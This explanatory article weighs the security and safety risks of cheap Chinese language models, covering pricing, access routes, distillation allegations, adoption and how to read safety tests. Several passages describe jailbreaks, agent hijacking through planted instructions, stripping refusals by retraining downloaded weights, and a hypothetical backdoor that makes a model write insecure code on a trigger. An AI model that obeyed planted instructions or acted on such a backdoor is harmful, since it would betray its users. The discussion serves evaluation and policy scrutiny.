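# Do low-cost Chinese AI models pose security or safety risks? How to test the claim and what the tests have found

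## The models, their prices and the ways of using them

Since the end of 2024, Chinese companies have released large language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that approach the best American models in ability and usually cost far less to use. Most are open-weight, which means that the developer publishes the model's weights, the billions of numerical settings learned in training that determine how it responds to a prompt. Anyone with large enough computers can then download the model, run it and alter it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, keep the weights of their main models secret and sell access instead.

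Whether Chinese models are dangerous has become a political question in the United States, and people who argue about it often fail to separate three kinds of worry. The first comes from the models' Chinese origin, because their developers answer to Chinese law and perhaps to the Chinese state. The second comes from open weights and applies equally to an open-weight model from California, because nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded. The third comes from weak safety work, which can happen in any country and with any kind of model.

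### Developers and models

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, began the series. It released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, according to its release list for programmers (DeepSeek, 2026). R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The company's app soon became the top free app on the iPhone, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

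DeepSeek's V3.1, V3.2, R1 and the revised R1 of May 2025 all kept the design of V3, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. DeepSeek replaced that design only with V4, which appeared in preview in April 2026. Test results from 2025 are therefore evidence about the older design, and applying them to V4 or to V4.1-Flash, the cheaper model that followed in September, needs a justification.

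Moonshot AI, a Beijing company founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models. Graham and Xu write in *Kimi's Tightrope* that the first Kimi was closed and so poorly received that Moonshot decided to open the weights of later generations. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. Moonshot followed it in October with K3.1 Pro. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected it to become the world's strongest open-weight model once Moonshot published the weights, which the company promised for 4 November.

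Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM models. It is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which means American firms need a licence to export controlled goods to it. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models, which other developers have adapted more than any other family.

The prices below are each developer's list prices for its own service, in US dollars per million input tokens and per million output tokens. Tokens are the unit of billing. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines a token as the smallest unit of text that the model recognises, which can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark.

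| Model | Developer | Date | Input / output price | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | DeepSeek | 26 December 2024 | – | Yes |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | about $0.55 / – | Yes |
| V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Preview 24 April 2026, full release 13 August | $0.66 / $1.98, double at peak hours (September 2026) | Yes |
| V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 10 September 2026, update 17 October | $0.15 / $0.60, double at peak hours (September 2026) | Yes |
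| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026, weights 27 July | $3 / $15 | Yes, under Moonshot's own licence |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026 | – | Promised for 4 November |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | By July and by September 2026 | – | Yes |
| Qwen family | Alibaba | Many releases | Varies by version | Most of them |

The R1 price comes from the newsletter Memorandum, which contrasted it with more than $15 for comparable OpenAI models. The V4.1-Flash prices come from Franzen (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. These prices change often. DeepSeek launched V4-Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens and listed it at $0.87 in late May. By early September it was charging $1.98 for most of the week and $3.96 in the busiest weekday hours. A claim that a Chinese model costs some fraction of an American one therefore needs a date and, where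 prices vary during the day, a time.

### Three ways of using a model

Most people use these models through the developer's own app, and most programmers use them through its API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Either way, the prompt and any attached files go to servers the developer controls. Sending data to those servers raises concerns about who can read it, how long the company keeps it and which government can demand it.

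The developer of a hosted service also decides which model answers each request. When DeepSeek (2026) launched V4.1-Flash, it announced that from 14 September it would send every request for V4-Pro to the new model. DeepSeek reversed the plan before it took effect, according to a blog post by the vendor Yotta Labs (2026). Otherwise, customers who had tested V4-Pro for safety would have received a different model under the old name. Hosted services can also go down. DeepSeek's servers were unreachable for about five hours in October, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*, and some experts attributed the outage to a shortage of computing power.

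The hosted service, however, has a safety advantage because it allows more safeguards, the measures a developer takes against misuse. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, for example by teaching the model to refuse requests for malware. When they host the model, they can also filter prompts and answers, have staff look for abuse, and close accounts. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse, gets around the training, but a filter may still block the prompt or the answer.

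A second way to use a model is through another company that has downloaded the weights and sells access. Doubleword, for instance, offers DeepSeek's V4-Pro at $1.32 and $3.96 for immediate answers, the same as DeepSeek's own peak rates. The customer's data goes to the host and need not reach Hangzhou. But the weights are the same, so they keep whatever DeepSeek trained into them, including the readiness to refuse or comply, any political slant, and any backdoor (hidden behaviour that somebody has deliberately put into a model and that appears only on a particular trigger). The host does not get DeepSeek's filters and may or may not supply its own.

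For Kimi K3, this route keeps a commercial tie to the developer, Moonshot. Under the custom licence described in The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, a business that sells access to the model and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Graham and Xu call that threshold comically low because almost every cloud platform exceeds it. Companies that run K3 for internal purposes should still owe nothing.

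When users run a model on their own machines, no outside company can see their data, swap the model or switch it off. K3 is hard to run this way because the download is 1.56 terabytes. Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay* cites the *New York Times*' judgement that the model is too large for a standard computer, so most users will go through Moonshot or a licensed host. Running it independently takes a rack of expensive processors at a company, university or government office. Smaller models need less hardware.

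Running downloaded weights gives a criminal the same privacy it gives a hospital. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, and the developer will never know. In the foreword to a November 2026 report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China said that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The same risk applies to any open-weight model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which someone could in principle retrain in the same way.

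Using a model as an agent adds a risk however the model is accessed. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by reading mail, running code or browsing the web. If it obeys an instruction that someone has planted in an email, it makes little difference whose server the model runs on. Moving a model from a server in Hangzhou to one in Ohio changes who receives the data, but it doesn't establish how the model will behave.

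### What "low-cost" means

Journalists and officials use "cheap" to describe at least three things: what a developer charges per token, what a user pays to get a task done, and what the developer spent on training. A model can be cheap by one of these measures and expensive by another.

Take the price per token and the cost of a finished task. Models differ in how many tokens they use on the same job and in how often they succeed. The cost of one solved task is roughly the tokens per attempt times the price per token, divided by the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose model A charges $1 per million tokens, uses 60,000 tokens per attempt and solves half its tasks. An attempt costs 6 cents and a solved task 12. Model B charges $4 per million, uses 10,000 tokens and solves four tasks in five. Its attempts cost 4 cents, its solved tasks 5. B has four times the token price and is less than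 half as expensive to use. (The numbers are invented, but the situation is common enough, particularly with reasoning models, which can write a great deal before they answer.)

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported on three DeepSeek models and four American ones in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Across 13 performance benchmarks, one US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, for a similar level of performance. NIST's heading, that DeepSeek models cost more than comparable US models, is broader than this finding. CAISI showed that a buyer in 2025 could find at least one American model that did the same work for less, which someone who compared only the price lists would have missed.

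That finding was also about V3.1. CAISI repeated the exercise with V4-Pro in April 2026, comparing it with GPT-5.4 mini, which it chose as the American model most competitive on cost. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek both raised and cut its prices in the following months, so a rerun today could give a different result again.

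The ratios are much larger for token prices. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) cites the House committees' figure that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token than Chinese ones, but cautions that the committees did not work out the cost of running a model on one's own hardware. *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, gives an off-peak price of $0.59 per million output tokens for the October update of V4.1-Flash, against $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also puts the cost of a coding task at about $0.20 and says this is far below a tenth of what comparable American models cost, but does not name those models.

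Moonshot's flagship, Kimi K3, costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, about the same as a mid-range Western model. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reports that a task cost around $0.94 with K3, similar to GPT-5.6 Sol and roughly half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. "Low-cost" describes DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash well, but it fits K3 only in comparison with the most expensive American models.

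A low price also does not prove that production costs are low. The House chairmen say the leading Chinese developers run at heavy losses, supported by state investment funds and subsidised computing, and Herald Business reports that fees in China are so low that losses grow with the number of users. Developers that sell at a loss may raise their prices later, as Moonshot has.

The widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. The company multiplied about 2.8 million hours of processor time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers only the final training of V3, and excludes earlier research, trial runs, salaries and the purchase of the machines. Newspapers often gave it as the cost of R1, but it leaves out the further training needed to make R1 from V3. The figure may be accurate for V3's final training run, but people were wrong to compare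 it with the whole research budget of an American laboratory.

### The distillation allegation

US officials say the figure also omits distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The practice itself is ordinary. The Decoder, citing the technical paper, reports that for V4 DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models of its own and then had a single student model learn from all of them. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

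The most detailed accusation is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory of 8 September 2026 from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge.

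According to the agencies, the Chinese companies get around American developers' regional restrictions by sending requests through "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that conceal where a request comes from. The agencies say the companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk, share them among teams, and spread the traffic over several cloud providers and resellers so that no single one sees the pattern. When a provider blocks one path, software moves the requests to another. Much of the effort goes into extracting the models' written reasoning. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports that by mid-2026 Z.ai had allegedly distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for that purpose.

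On this account, distillation is the core of the companies' development work. The agencies call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data. If they are right, American firms paid for part of what made the Chinese models cheap to train.

The advisory's timeline conflicts with the models' release dates, though. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the twelve include Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of that September, so DeepSeek could not have distilled them by mid-2025. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the only models on the list that existed were some of the GPT-4 models.

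In the advisory, "R1 and V3" may mean the whole family, which DeepSeek kept updating through V3.2 in December 2025, and the later American models could have contributed to the later updates. But in that case "mid-2025" is the wrong end date, and most of the list has no bearing on the R1 that startled the markets. The list for Moonshot also oddly includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI gave away. These problems do not refute the central charge, but because of them the advisory cannot be used to determine which American model went into which Chinese one.

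None of the six companies immediately answered a request for comment, according to Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Before the agencies complained, OpenAI had investigated DeepSeek over distillation in early 2025, and Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in 2026 and then Alibaba in June. An American company has used the practice too. Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models.

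The allegation matters less to the question of risk than its prominence suggests. It concerns how the companies obtained their models' abilities, and whether a model was built through theft does not determine whether it is safe to run.

### How many people use them

The harm any flaw could do depends on how widely the models are used, which has been measured only roughly. The most quoted figure comes from OpenRouter, an American service that routes requests to many models. According to the House committees, as cited by Uren, 60% of the tokens that American users requested there in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. eWeek's headline, *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, attributes the whole 60% to Chinese models, but the committees' weaker claim is safer to repeat. Either figure would be a steep rise from late 2024, when, according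 to Memorandum, Chinese open models had almost no share of OpenRouter's traffic.

The committees rightly warn that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because a company that runs the weights on its own hardware isn't counted in OpenRouter's billing. The data also err in the other direction, because people use routers to shop around among models, and a bank with a direct contract with OpenAI or Anthropic isn't counted either. The 60% figure therefore describes OpenRouter's customers, not the Chinese share of American AI use.

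Download figures show a similar pattern. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that China has overtaken the United States there. CAISI found in 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January of that year. Developers also build on the models they download. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counted over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen in March, and Just Security reports more than 200,000. Download counts don't measure how much a model is used, because a company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, and a hobbyist may download ten models without using any of them.

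The House committees also examined three companies over seven months. Airbnb has put Alibaba models into its customer support, and DoorDash has authorised and deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's summary of the report, *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. All three companies told the committees that they choose models by performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

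Cursor's case shows why nobody has a good count. A programmer who used Composer 2 was indirectly using a Chinese model under an American name. The chairmen stress in their foreword that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without saying where it came from. They conclude that the country is repeating its experience with Huawei's telecoms equipment, and their recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal systems. Uren agrees with them about dependence and the need for a good American alternative. But he finds the report "a bit handwavy" on the specific dangers of using the models, because its warning about risks that ordinary evaluations might not detect could apply to any AI system.

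## What a claim of "no evidence of concern" has to show

Reassurances about Chinese models can be as vague as the warnings that Uren criticised. "There is no evidence of concern" may be true of one danger, one model and one way of using it, while nobody has examined the others. Three public statements about DeepSeek leave out much of what a reader would need to know to check them against test results.

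### Three statements and their missing parts

Eric Hartford, a programmer who makes AI models, attacked CAISI's September 2025 report on DeepSeek as a political hit piece. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he wrote that the report offers "zero evidence" of backdoors, surveillance mechanisms or malicious code in DeepSeek's weights. By contrast, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that the report shows why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". In a February 2025 interview on the *ChinaTalk* podcast (Schneider, 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" on questions about biological weapons.

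A claim of "no evidence of concern" can be tested once the speaker specifies the risk, who bears it, how those people access the model, and what the model is being compared with.

Hartford's claim comes closest. It covers the risk that the weights secretly send out the user's data when run on the user's own machine. He separates this from hosting by a third company and from using DeepSeek's app and API, where he grants that sending data to Chinese servers is a real problem. He also proposes running the weights with a network monitor open to check that no data leaves. This is a good test for the risk he has in mind, since weights can't send anything by themselves, but it would miss a backdoor in the model's behaviour. If somebody had trained a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain company, the monitor would show nothing, and the user would then install the flawed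 code.

The findings in NIST's announcement of the CAISI report cover performance, cost, agent hijacking (attack by planted instructions), jailbreaks, political narratives and adoption. Hartford is right that the report contains no evidence of backdoors, but this does not show that the models have none, because CAISI does not appear to have looked for them.

Lutnick infers danger from "DeepSeek trailing far behind", but a less capable model may be a bad purchase without being dangerous. Lower ability even reduces the risk of misuse, because a model that is worse at attacking computers is less help to an attacker. "Foreign AI" would also include a model from France, and CAISI had tested only three models, all from DeepSeek. Perhaps he meant dependence on a supplier that Beijing can influence, which is a serious worry, though benchmark scores can't show it. The announcement itself makes a more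 careful claim, that shortcomings in security and censorship may pose a risk to developers, consumers and national security.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that the model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing the information. He added, in a part of the remark that people often leave out, that he did not think the models of the day were "literally dangerous" in this way, though they might become so later that year or the next. His judgment of the danger depended on the models' ability as well as their safeguards. A model that refuses nothing does little harm if it knows little that would help someone make a weapon, but a more knowledgeable successor with the same lack of safeguards could do a great deal. Amodei did not say which version Anthropic had tested, by what method, or whether it had used the weights or DeepSeek's own service. Judging by the date of his remark, R1 is about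 the newest version it could have been.

### When nobody has published a test

Often there is no evidence because nobody has tested for problems, or because those who did have not published the results. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, published a count of how often Chinese developers publish safety tests for their models. It covered 857 models that nine leading developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

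The press has quoted two figures from the SemiAnalysis count, 3.6% and nine releases, which measure different things. The 3.6% is the share of releases, 31 in total, for which SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to a specific model. The nine releases, 1.1% of the total, are those among the 31 whose result was available by launch day. Another 16 got theirs later, after a median delay of 42 days and in one case 349, according to Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, a report on a Russian security site. The press accounts do not explain the timing of the other six. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

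The counting method lowers the percentage. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis required a number or a substantive conclusion, for instance about harmful output, jailbreaks or privacy, and gave no credit for a general statement that a company had tested its model. It also did not apply a main model's result to that model's other sizes and variants, so a company that tested its flagship thoroughly and then released it in eight sizes would score one out of eight. The sample also includes 116 research models that few people ever used. SemiAnalysis itself warns against using the percentages to rank companies by safety.

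Other findings from the same review depend less on how one counts variants. Antipov reports that only four of the nine launch-day publications described how safely the model behaves, and only three documents contained tests of cyber or biological capabilities. According to The Indian Express, no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model together with public tests that covered cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The lack of evidence that these models are dangerous in those three respects therefore often reflects a lack of published tests.

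A lack of published test results doesn't prove that the companies ran no tests. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, who studies Chinese AI regulation, says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that developers must run many tests and submit the results to regulators. The overwhelming majority of this work, though, concerns political content and social issues. Chinese officials may therefore know much more about whether a model discusses forbidden subjects than about whether it helps somebody attack a power station. Arab48 notes that DeepSeek publicly says it conducts safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models. It may well do so, but outsiders have no way to check.

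SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, but a count that included every small variant since 2021 would presumably lower their percentages too. The review shows that there is little public testing of Chinese models, but it doesn't show how much less there is than for models developed elsewhere.

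### How much a clean result proves

A model that fails every attempt to break into a system in a test may still be capable of doing it. Kimi K3, for example, scored zero out of 41 on a test of its ability to attack computer systems, but that result alone doesn't prove that it can't.

The arithmetic allows less than that. If the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of 41 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^41. The usual convention is to ask how large *p* could be before that chance drops below 5%:

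(1 − *p*)^41 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/41) ≈ 0.07

Zero successes in 41 trials rules out success rates above about 7%, at one-sided 95% confidence, but not lower rates. A model that succeeds 7% of the time would still record no successes in about one of every twenty such tests. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so the tester needs about 300 trials without a success to bring it down to 1%.

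A rate of a few per cent may not be reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. An attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Low prices can increase the risk by making more attempts affordable. *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Artificial Analysis' figures for a complex workload, which cost $0.03 with DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $3.15 with Claude Fable 5. At those prices, $30 would pay for a thousand attempts with the first model and nine with the second. The more expensive model may succeed far more often per attempt, so we can't tell from price alone which is more useful to a criminal.

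The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the real situations we care about. Statistics can't guarantee that resemblance. ExploitBench, a public benchmark that CAISI uses, tests whether a model can write exploits, which are pieces of code that use a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow. All 41 flaws in the benchmark are in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and CAISI allowed each model 300 messages per flaw. Zero successes on this test would be weak evidence about whether a model could exploit flaws in old file servers, or whether it could succeed if an attacker allowed it 3,000 messages per flaw.

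Running more trials doesn't help find a hidden flaw if the test can't detect it. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw, so a model picked at random has a 10% chance of being flawed. Suppose also that the test never raises a false alarm.

If 100 of 1,000 models are flawed and a test catches 20% of the flaws, it finds 20 flawed models and passes 980, of which 80 are flawed. A model that passes then has an 8.2% chance of being flawed (80/980), down from 10% before the test, so the tester has learned almost nothing. If the test catches 90%, it passes 910 models, of which 10 are flawed, and the chance falls to 1.1%. In general, if the probability of a flaw is *π* before the test and the test catches a share *s* of flaws, the probability after a clean result is *π*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *πs*).

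Both testers can truthfully report that they found no evidence of a flaw, but they differ in *s*. Without an estimate of *s*, readers can't judge how strongly a clean result counts against there being a flaw. For backdoors, testers can estimate *s* by planting some in test models and measuring what share the method finds. Nobody has publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model so far, but how reassuring that is depends on what share of backdoors the searches would have caught.

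The starting probability also matters. Someone who starts at 50%, perhaps because they distrust the developer's government, ends up at 44% after the weak test and 9% after the strong one. The optimist ends up at 8% and 1%. The weak test therefore leaves the two about as far apart as they were, while the strong one brings them within 8 percentage points of each other. Part of the public argument over Chinese models arises because people with different starting points are reading weak tests.

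CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes two kinds of attack that CAISI uses to test whether planted instructions can hijack an agent. For the first, CAISI tries 31 attacks from public internet sources and picks the most effective against each model. For the second, an automated system keeps inventing new attacks and adapts them to the model being tested. A clean result on the public attacks is weaker evidence than one on the new attacks, because a developer could have trained its model against the public ones.

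### When the result is about an older model

A careful result can also go out of date within weeks. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July 2026. On 14 August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on the model's successor, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had tuned to do better at cyber tasks.

Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about new models, quotes a test by Anthropic's red team, the staff who probe models for dangerous abilities. GLM-5.2 did not succeed in any of the tasks in question, and GLM-5.3 succeeded in some. The claim that there was no evidence of this ability in Z.ai's models was therefore correct in July but wrong when repeated in October on the basis of the same July report.

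The error can run the other way too, when a critic goes on quoting a bad result after the developer has repaired the weakness.

### What CAISI's set-up can and cannot show

CAISI tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, but it downloaded the weights of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It did not test the APIs of Z.ai, DeepSeek or other hosts, and it warns that doing so might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

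This is a sensible way to examine what a company would get if it ran the model itself. But the results don't cover how DeepSeek's app stores data or any filter that DeepSeek puts around its hosted model. DeepSeek says it has such a "risk control system". Researchers at the China Media Project tried jailbreaks on DeepSeek's website, where the system was presumably running, and found the results "hardly encouraging", according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. A handful of successful attempts shows that the filter can fail, but it isn't enough to estimate how often.

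The set-up also affects the comparison between countries. When CAISI measured ability, it used versions of the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. It switched them on to measure safeguards, as the public would find them. The safeguard tests therefore compared American models with system-level filters to Chinese models that had only the safeguards their developers had trained into the weights. That comparison is useful to a buyer choosing between the two, but it doesn't show which developer was better at training its model to refuse.

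The test understates the risk of deliberate misuse of the Chinese models. CAISI tried to get around the models' trained-in refusals with prompts alone, but a determined user can download the weights and remove the refusals. CAISI therefore calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model.

Small choices in how a test is run can also affect the results. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and without it GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower. To check that it was running the model properly, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published results. CAISI's biology test records whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct. A model that confidently gave wrong instructions would therefore look unsafe on the test, even though those instructions would be of little use to a terrorist.

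The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, assessed Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights, so the testers must have used a hosted version or received the weights early.

The table lists the main public tests discussed so far and what each of them covers.

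| Tester | Model | Date | What the test covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as told to ChinaTalk | DeepSeek, version not named | By February 2025 | Willingness to give bioweapons information that is hard to find elsewhere |
| CAISI, as announced by NIST | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Ability, cost, agent hijacking, jailbreaks, Chinese state narratives, adoption |
| China Media Project, in Lingua Sinica | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-3-Max | – | Jailbreaks for weapons and drug instructions |
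| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | Ability and cost |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Ability, cyber attack, agent hijacking, refusal of cyber and biology requests |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyber attack only, preliminary |
| Z.ai, as reported by Axios | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Cyber attack |
| Anthropic, as quoted by Willison | GLM-5.3 | By September 2026 | Cyber attack |

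Cyber attack appears in half the rows. None of these tests covers what happens to data that users send to a Chinese company or checks for backdoors.

### Added risk and the right comparison

Suppose a test finds that a Chinese model explains how to make a poison. How alarming this is depends on the added risk, which is the risk the model creates beyond what people could already do with other available models and tools. If the same explanation is in every chemistry library, the added risk is close to zero, however badly the model scores.

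Three comparisons are fair, and they measure different things. Comparing the Chinese model with a closed American one, such as GPT-5, shows what a customer would gain or lose by switching. It doesn't show why the two differ, because they differ in origin, in whether the weights are public and in the safety work behind them. Comparing it with an American open-weight model, such as gpt-oss, holds openness constant, so any remaining gap comes from the particular developers or from origin. Comparing it with only a search engine and a library shows whether AI adds to the danger.

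Hartford is wrong that CAISI "didn't compare to other open models", since gpt-oss was one of the four American models in the 2025 report. He calls its larger version easy to jailbreak. But he also asks where Llama, Mistral and Falcon were, and one open-weight model is a small sample. An average over all the American models would also hide any gap between gpt-oss and the closed ones. Hartford predicts that Llama would have done as badly as DeepSeek. He might be right, but this is only a prediction, and someone could test it in an afternoon of computing.

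He also wanted a comparison with GPT-3, from 2020. This would be historically interesting and might show that American developers once went through the same stage, but it has no bearing on added risk, because attackers today can choose from current models.

In Amodei's test, Anthropic asked for information that people can't find on Google or easily in textbooks, so the test was at least designed to compare having a model with having none. CAISI's biology test has no such baseline. It can show that one model answers more readily than another, but a further study would be needed to show whether the answers help anybody.

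Added risk is a weak standard if each new open-weight model is compared only with the last, because every release can pass while the total danger grows a little each time. Nobody can recall published weights, so each release permanently becomes part of what people "could already do". The first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level of ability therefore creates most of the added risk, whichever country it comes from, and later models at that level add hardly any. It makes sense to compare a new model with what was available a year or two ago as well as with last month's rival.

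### Who publishes the tests

Claims that a model is dangerous need the same scrutiny as claims that it is safe. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 100 of which have hidden flaws, suppose the test catches 90% of the flawed models but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It flags 90 flawed models and 45 sound ones, so one alarm in three is false. If testers publish only the alarms, the public sees only those 135 models and will think the problem is far more common than it is.

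Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, sees a similar habit in Washington's fear of losing the AI race. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she argues that anxious people overreact to selective evidence and take "examples as the whole landscape". She is writing about how capable Chinese AI is, but people can just as easily make the same mistake about how dangerous it is.

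Nearly everyone who publishes a test has something to gain from the result. Anthropic sells a model that costs about a hundred times as much per task as DeepSeek's cheapest, according to figures in the Los Angeles Times, and Amodei used the same interview to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. When he later called for slower development, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed the call as a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that some Chinese researchers have concluded that the American warnings are motivated only by hostility to China.

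CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented its 2025 report as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI". President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI's tasks include assessing the state of international competition. Z.ai has the opposite interest. It reported no cyber, agent-security or safeguard results for GLM-5.2, but for GLM-5.3 it published strong scores on writing exploits and claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws. High scores on such tests can attract customers even though regulators may see them as a warning. Hartford makes "uncensored" models, as he says at the end of his essay, and his work would be an obvious target if governments came to treat weak refusals as a security threat.

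This is a reason to check the results, but it doesn't show that any of them are false. Some statements need less checking because they go against the speaker's interest, such as Amodei's statement that DeepSeek's models were not yet dangerous and CAISI's 2026 finding that V4-Pro was mostly cheaper than its American rival.

Hartford objects that outsiders can't reproduce CAISI's private benchmarks, which is a fair criticism. But developers can train a model on a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, which inflates its scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did much worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private, although Z.ai's account of public coding benchmarks placed GLM-5.2 above Opus 4.6. A reasonable compromise is to let a second institute run the private test. Britain's part in the Kimi K3 assessment goes some way towards this, though Britain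 is an American ally. If a Chinese laboratory ran the same tests and got the same results, that would persuade more people than another US government report.

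## Checking the app and the hosted service for risks to data

CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so its results concern how the models behave. Someone who types a medical question into DeepSeek's app may also worry about who else can read it. Who can read it depends on the company's servers, its app and the laws it operates under, and very little on the model.

### What a user sends and how to check where it goes

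The model usually receives the whole conversation again with each new message, because it stores nothing between requests. Attached files are sent too, and a coding tool may add large parts of a company's source code. The app also sends details of the phone it runs on. Encryption protects data in transit, but in an ordinary service the server has to decrypt the text before the model can process it. The operator can therefore read and keep the text, as can a contractor with access to the servers, an intruder, or a government that can compel the operator or contractor to hand it over.

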